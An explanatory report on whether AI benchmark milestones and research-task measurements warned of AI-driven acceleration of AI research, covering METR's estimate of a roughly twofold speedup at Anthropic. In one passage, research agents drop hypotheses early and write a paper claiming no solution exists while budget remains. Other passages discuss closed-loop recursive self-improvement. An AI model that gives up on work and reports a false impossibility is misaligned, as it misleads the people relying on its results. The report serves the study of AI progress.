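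GLUE, released in 2018, is a set of nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model's average score passed that of non-expert people by early July 2019, about fifteen months after GLUE's release. Researchers had already released a harder set, SuperGLUE. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, with 90.3 against 89.8.

The ARC-AGI tests measure abstraction with as little language as possible. François Chollet introduced the first in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help. Language models did badly for years, and OpenAI's GPT-4o still scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's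 o3 reached 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve almost none of its puzzles at about that time, though people often solve them in a few minutes. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, above the average of about 60% for the people the foundation had tested.

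ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, requires the test-taker to explore small game-like environments and work out the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. The best model available when the test was released scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the foundation, reports that the model scored 99.9% on the same day with software that includes features OpenAI designed for managing long contexts.

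The table measures the lead time from each result to October 2025.

| Result | Date | Lead time to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of human-level Chinese–English news translation | March 2018 | 7 years 7 months |
| Human score passed on GLUE | by July 2019 | 6 years 3 months |
| Over 90% on Winograd schemas | 2019 | about 6 years |
| Human score passed on SuperGLUE | January 2021 | 4 years 9 months |
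| Over 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | 10 months |
| Average human score passed on ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | none (4 months late) |
| 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | none (11 months late) |

### How the milestones do as precursors

Models passed all the language tests and the first abstraction test before October 2025, early enough for those milestones to be precursors of AI-assisted acceleration. They had not passed the later abstraction tests by then. A complete match with human concepts did not come early enough either, unless the models behind the acceleration are far more human-like than any that researchers have examined. Such a match could still come before a closed loop, which has not happened yet.

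The lead times are much less helpful, because no one can calculate them until the acceleration happens. Someone who saw DeBERTa pass SuperGLUE in January 2021 had almost five years before the acceleration but no way to know it, even from earlier results. Preparing at any point in those years would have been reasonable, but the scores gave no reason to expect the acceleration in 2025 rather than 2035.

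ARC-AGI-1 comes closest to a usable warning. The foundation announced the result publicly in December 2024, so observers could notice it almost immediately. The lead time turned out to be ten months, so a nine-month response begun at once would have left one month. But nobody knew the lead time then, and the score alone was not a reason to begin such a response that day.

The short lead times also depend on when the acceleration began, which is uncertain because the acceleration is clearest in unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. If the acceleration began six months later, in April 2026, the lead times for language would still be between five and eight years, but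 ARC-AGI-2 would have come two months before the acceleration instead of four months after it.

The language tests do worst on specificity. By 2018, models beat people on a reading-comprehension test while remaining "useless for most tasks", as Second Thoughts puts it. A government that treated each result from 2018 to 2021 as a sign of imminent self-improvement would have raised at least four alarms and seen no self-improvement for years. The tests measured skill at short, well-defined problems, and developers could improve that skill without getting closer to a system that could do research.

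Public tests are easier to observe than anything inside a model, but they have weaknesses. Astra's two scores from the same day differ by 37 percentage points, so a threshold has to specify the software as well as the test. Public scores also lag behind what unreleased models can do. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's acceleration came from internal models it had not released. Tests can also quickly stop being informative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months.

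Studies of representations need access to a model's internal activity, so Shani and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5. Developers have that access but may take time to use it or to publish. The Claude 4.5 models that Gurnee and colleagues examined came out between September and November 2025, around the start of the acceleration. Anthropic presented the findings in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) on 6 July, eight to ten months later. That delay alone would have used up most of the lead time ARC-AGI-1 gave.

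This evidence comes from one acceleration at one company. A single case can refute a general claim, such as the claim that AI research speeds up soon after models match people on language tests, but it takes several cases to show how often milestones give false alarms or how much lead times vary. Coincidences are also hard to rule out with only one case. The ten months between ARC-AGI-1 and the acceleration might reflect a skill that the puzzles and AI research share. But models now pass some difficult test every few months, so people will be able to find one that was passed in the year before any acceleration. To learn whether passing a test gives warning, they would have to name the test beforehand.

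## From using language to doing AI research

Skill at AI research should give a more specific warning than skill at language, because AI systems would need it to improve themselves without human help. But research takes many skills, and AI systems have not acquired them all at once. They write code and run experiments well but are much worse at choosing what to study and recognising a dead end. These two weaker skills are also the hardest to test.

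### Dividing the work

Tracking the automation of research requires a list of what researchers do. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, found the usual source, the occupational database O*NET, much too vague. The first task O*NET lists for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything they do. Epoch AI drew up a more detailed list for AI companies, which OpenAI has used to sort its agents' work. It divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

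In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish researchers' tasks without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more of the breakdown. Three rows (communication, analysis and infrastructure) are broad categories, and the other three are single tasks.

| Work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
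| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

The lowest figure is for a type of coding, even though coding is supposed to be what these agents do best. "AI can write code" is therefore too broad a milestone, since it is true of some code and mostly false of other code at the same company. The table doesn't cover deciding what to work on, which researchers seldom hand to agents. TechRadar reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and experiment planning, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

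### Code and experiments with a fixed goal

Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and a program can check the result. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old and is scored on its running time, so the test needs no human or AI judge. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

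As Anthropic points out, the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. METR tried a similar task with little room left. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and they had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six AI models try to improve on that time, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The best two were Opus 4.8, which gained about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, which gained about 1%. METR estimates that people put in about 16 hours of work for each 1%. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

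Similar skills therefore look superhuman in one test and modest in the other. The speedrun may better resemble work at a leading company, where researchers have already found the easy improvements. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents reportedly beat a human baseline on the speedrun through a large automated search.

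Agents can also design experiments well if the goal stays fixed. In Anthropic's safety project of April 2026, they had to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

share closed = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The score is the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which the score did not measure.

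### Reading results and choosing the next step

Deciding what to do after a surprising result is harder to score. Anthropic tested this using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It picked the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

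These moments favour the model because the researcher had chosen badly in every one. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Nobody has published how common each kind of moment is, but if they were equally common, a model that scored 64% on the first kind and 20% on the second would make the better choice 42% of the time, and the researcher would still be the better guide.

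The judge is another weak point because it had the outcome of the researcher's choice but could only estimate the outcome of the model's. It may also share the preferences of the models it was judging. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were judged on the same moments.

METR has begun to test judgement more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is its latest evaluation of public models. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did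 worse than people.

### Whole projects, and knowing when to stop

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data reaching a model that works on tables has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for renting chips. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

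The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software the agents ran on. Of the 11 study collaborators who made a prediction, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own first ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the early results were weak. The agent working on changed data rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but instead of trying a seventh, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist.

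Both agents could consult AI reviewers, including one they ran themselves. In about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They gave up on ideas too early but never abandoned failing papers. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same way.

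This is the most direct evidence about open-ended research, and it comes from only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias would have to be strong to explain such low scores, but it could have affected which failures the team noticed in the agents' logs. The results also may not hold for stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited what the model could do in frontier AI research.

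### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put progress on a single scale. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR computes it in four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
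2. The model attempts every task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program scores each attempt.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has this form, where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

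P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is one half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed on 65% of 6-hour tasks and 35% of 24-hour tasks. If β is below 0.25 for most models, METR considers that task length predicts success too poorly for a horizon to mean much.

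The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so:

0.6 × log₂(h ÷ t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

log₂(h ÷ t) ≈ 2.3

t ≈ h ÷ 5

With a typical β, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about two and a half hours, and even 80% is a low success rate for work that nobody checks.

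The two horizons have grown at similar rates, but they are not independent, so this is weaker confirmation than it seems. METR explains in a note on the method's limits that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks change its whole shape. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has become no worse at any task.

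*How to game the METR plot* shows how a poor fit can distort the 50% figure too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. The post also criticizes the large conclusions people were drawing from just 14 samples.

### The trend and the 16-hour limit

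METR's figures have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written after METR revised its tasks in early 2026, similarly puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

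To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where she works, had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12.5 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the interval covers more than fourteen months of progress. An observer waiting for a 40-hour horizon could not have told whether it had already arrived or was still a year away.

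For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that higher values are unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November update adds much longer tasks, but the human times for these are again estimates. Using estimates lets METR extend the scale more cheaply than paying experts to work for weeks on each task, but it makes the baseline less certain.

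### Tests and real research

A time horizon also depends on the kinds of tasks METR includes. METR has listed ways in which its original tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes the list at length in *Against the METR graph*. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Most benchmarks have similar limits because, as Epoch AI points out, developers want to run them quickly and often, which restricts the benchmarks to clean, close-ended tasks.

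OpenAI's records of messier research work show its agents' unaided success rising between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Since the agents still failed at more than half of the shorter tasks, their 50% horizon on real research was probably no more than about four hours. Eight months earlier, METR had put a public model's horizon at 12 hours. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI estimated the human times and its researchers chose which tasks to hand over, but the gap is large.

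In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data that the gap is also widening. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This shows that AI is becoming capable of reliable, unsupervised work more slowly than the chart suggests. It is weaker evidence that overall progress is slow, since agents' success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

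OpenAI claimed to have reached its "research intern" milestone in September, meaning a system that is supposed to handle some tasks of a few days. It also reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Both can be true because an intern works under human direction, and the definition sets no success rate and no limit on help. Without those thresholds, nobody outside OpenAI can date the milestone. An observer with a stricter standard could put it months later without disputing any of OpenAI's data.

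OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would need less supervision and could set its own research questions. Such a system would be much closer to a closed loop, and it would depend on the abilities that existing tests measure least well.

### Why the last skills are the worst measured

Tests are weakest at measuring how well models choose research directions, partly because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score practice attempts, and a program that can do this can also score a benchmark. So the skills that are easiest to measure are often the easiest to train, and models soon get nearly full marks on them. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, went from low single digits to saturation in two years. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce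 published research from its code and data, went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. Choosing a research direction is harder to train this way, and hard to test, because success is slow to confirm and people disagree about it.

As automation advances, observers are likely to see high scores on everything that a program can check and to have little evidence about the rest. Collecting that evidence is slow, which reduces the usable warning. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, experts took days to review each paper, and by the time the results came out, the team was already planning to repeat the work with newer models.

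How much this matters depends on whether the event is a speedup in AI progress or a closed loop. When progress at Anthropic sped up around October 2025, the best public models had time horizons of about three to five hours on METR's tasks, and public agents still failed at open-ended research the following summer. Unless Anthropic's unreleased models were far ahead, AI had not mastered open-ended research before the speedup, so that milestone could not have warned of it. Anthropic's explanation is that most AI progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be the ones that matter most for faster progress. A closed loop is different because no person would be left to choose problems or stop failing projects.

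Judgement could still improve quickly. Anthropic suggests that "research taste" may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, though it also allows that scaling up training may never produce it. The AI reviewers in the two case studies rejected nearly all of the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts found. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use them as scorers in reinforcement learning, and research judgement might then improve as coding did. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers may simply reject most of what they see. Researchers could test this by giving them a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers. If the reviewers could tell them apart, that would be a sign that research judgement had become trainable, and it could appear well before any agent wrote a good paper.

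## From automated research tasks to faster AI progress

AI systems can take over a large share of research work without making AI progress much faster, because the remaining work still takes as long as before. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours: 50 of coding, 30 of waiting for experiments to finish and 20 of deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 5 + 30 + 20 = 55 hours, so the speedup is:

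1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.20) = 1.8

Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, so the speedup would be only 2. Benson-Tilsen's arithmetic also illustrated this limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

The bottleneck also moves from coding to waiting. Coding took half of the original project but takes 9% of the faster one, while waiting takes 55%. If AI made the decisions ten times as fast too, the project would take 5 + 30 + 2 = 37 hours, a speedup of 2.7, and the researcher would spend about four-fifths of that time waiting. To speed the project up much more, a company would need more compute to finish experiments sooner, or better judgement to run fewer of them.

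The example is too pessimistic if researchers can work on something else while they wait, or if they use the hours they save to make their experiments more efficient. It is too optimistic if they spend many of those hours checking the AI's code.

A faster research team does not speed up AI progress by the same factor. Researchers use "uplift" for how much more a person or team gets done with AI help, and "acceleration" for the current rate of AI progress divided by an earlier rate. Progress also depends on training compute. If research and growing compute each accounted for half of progress, doubling only the speed of research would give an acceleration of 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Further advances may also get harder to find. For both reasons, METR thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising unless some other input had grown remarkably.

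### How much AI writes and how much it leads

The best-known measure of automation is the share of code that AI writes, which at Anthropic is more than 80%. This share doesn't measure how much time AI saves. An engineer who spends as long checking Claude's code as she would have spent writing her own saves no time. The share also cannot exceed 100%, so it has little room left to reflect further gains.

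Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

In the worked case, a researcher who codes ten times as fast finishes 1.8 times as many projects, and so produces 1.8 times as much code. Even instant coding would only double the amount of code. The eightfold rise therefore means that something else changed too. Claude may write longer code for the same job, researchers may take on projects that need more code, or AI may have shortened the rest of the work as well. Longer code for the same job adds nothing to research, but the other two changes may add a good deal.

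Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated the uplift from the eightfold figure. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as one written before 2025, and applied standard economic models. With every model, he got an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. His result depends on the assumption about quality, and Anthropic's own caveat gives reason to doubt that assumption.

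Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring research. It estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision, and it rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Suppose, generously, that the 26% needed no human time at all and that everything else went at its old pace. The speedup would be:

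1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Supervision takes time, so the real gain from this part of the work is probably smaller. But the calculation ignores any help Claude gives with the other 74%, where people lead. The index is therefore a poor measure of research speed, though it is more useful as a sign of how close the company is to a closed loop.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI trends whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads. But companies tend to hand over the easiest work first, and agents are still weak at choosing research directions and abandoning failed ideas, so the last part of the work could take much longer to hand over than the first.

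### Feeling faster and being faster

Asking people how much AI helps them is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

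METR had difficulty repeating the trial. Its follow-up (METR, 2026) quotes a developer who compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who feel this way avoid submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial underestimates its value. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. METR considered running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and using data on how developers use AI in ordinary work.

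Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

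The highest survey figure came that October, from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff. Those with access to the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

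Some of the answers could be honest even if overall progress is much slower than they suggest. If staff were thinking mainly of coding, a twelvefold gain in coding speed would speed up the whole project in the worked case by a factor of only 1.85. The doubling since Mythos 5 may be more informative than the figure of 12, provided that similar people answered similar questions both times. But doubling the coding speedup from 6 to 12 raises the overall speedup only from 1.71 to 1.85.

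### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure how much Anthropic as a whole had sped up. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, headcount, the amount of code produced and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests for data, but METR wrote that the company shared more overall than the two had first planned, according to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*.

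METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

The main estimate uses a capability index, a single score for each model that combines its results on many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls AECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year before and 19 points a year since, for example, the acceleration would be 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9. METR's estimate was in fact 1.9, so Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year. The answer depends a good deal on which data and methods go into it:

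| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 or 3) |

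The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. Other reasonable methods give answers as low as 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement accounts for doubts about method and the other evidence it saw. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on about 2 for October 2026, relative to March 2024 to October 2025, though they disagreed among themselves.

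Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's own models the better guide to its progress.

The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR added models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Outsiders cannot test these models, so they cannot check the part of the curve where the acceleration is clearest.

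METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. If models are improving more slowly at messier work, an acceleration of 2 overstates how fast they are becoming useful. METR said the figure could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated growth in a model's effects on the world.

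### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR, which had Anthropic's figures on training compute, was confident that faster growth in that compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute may still have grown, but steady growth would have contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, so it would not explain a change in the rate of progress.

Ruling out compute still leaves other causes, such as more researchers or an unusually good set of ideas. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 and called this substantially uncertain. If progress runs at twice the old rate, the increase equals the whole of the old rate. If AI supplies 80% of that increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it faster by a factor of:

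2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

If the true acceleration is 1.3, the same calculation gives only about 1.2. So METR's figures imply that AI has made a real difference to the speed of progress, but not that AI has doubled it.

In the worked case, faster coding alone could not even double a project's speed, which suggests one reason for caution about METR's 80%. If AI caused most of a twofold acceleration, it must also have helped with other work, or coding must have taken more than half of researchers' time. Anthropic redacted the evidence that might show which is true. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not publish key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that even the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

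An earlier dispute shows why it is difficult to attribute faster progress to AI. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a large improvement on its predecessors, and some observers wondered whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. In a passage quoted in a forum thread started by the user andsoitis, Anthropic traced the gain to particular human advances, made "without meaningful assistance from the models then available". The company added that it would watch for further acceleration, especially any it could plausibly trace to AI.

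This fits METR's timeline. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. Progress may therefore have sped up first because of human ideas and stayed fast because of AI. Someone who concluded from the April 2026 jump in scores that AI had begun to drive its own progress would have been too early, though this conclusion became more plausible by October.

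But Anthropic's way of assigning credit could also miss AI's contribution. The company looked for specific advances and asked who had made them. If AI shortens many routine tasks, researchers reach their next idea sooner, but the company would still credit the idea to them. To measure that help, it would have to estimate when the researchers would have had the idea without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

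### Public data show less

Public models provide weaker evidence of an acceleration since October 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, it estimated growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. If the industry-wide rate of progress had nearly doubled again in late 2025, the later figure should have been noticeably higher.

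Epoch AI's and METR's results can both be right, because Epoch AI's covers public models from many companies, while METR looked at Anthropic's internal models. Anthropic could have sped up from a slow start while the best public scores rose steadily, and METR says that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. The pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024, before AI agents did much research, so a near-doubling alone does not show that AI is responsible.

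Naam found that OpenAI's agents have become reliable more slowly than METR's chart predicted, which also points towards slower progress. That finding concerns messy work, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns scores on well-specified tasks. Both could be right if models are improving quickly at work that can be graded and more slowly at the rest. In that case, the acceleration would matter less for a closed loop, which would have to handle the messy work too.

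Revenue is an indirect measure of how useful AI has become, and its growth appears to have accelerated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he points out that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises.

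For example, suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue. If it did, growth would speed up for the industry as a whole.

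### Replies to METR

Anthropic largely accepted METR's conclusions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". In the same statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

Others were more alarmed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote about her colleagues' report as a reader, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold set in its safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He based this partly on METR's statement that it had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months.

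METR was less sure. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in its latest view. Faster progress could also continue without causing further acceleration. Rising scores on well-specified tasks do not show when AI will be able to take over the decisions that people at Anthropic still make.

The replies also show that the earlier milestones had given little warning to people who followed them closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. They knew about the coding agents, the benchmark scores and the share of code that AI wrote, but none of this had led them to predict a doubling. Mowshowitz was not surprised. He argues that people inside the companies had been saying for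 some time that progress was very fast, and that others should have believed them.

Anthropic described AI's effect on research speed more cautiously in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the speedup was 1.2 or 1.97.

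### How long an acceleration takes to notice

An acceleration is hard to detect early, even with complete data, because the new trend takes time to separate from the old one. Suppose a company's index had been rising by 15 points a year and then began rising 1.9 times as fast, or 28.5 points a year. The index would be only about 3.4 points above the old trend after three months, and 13.5 points above it after a year.

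If individual models typically score 4 points above or below the trend, one good model could easily account for the three-month gap. Observers would need several more models to rule that out, but a company may finish only a few large models a year. Observers would then have to work out whether AI had caused the change. METR published the first detailed outside estimate about thirteen months after the acceleration at Anthropic began.

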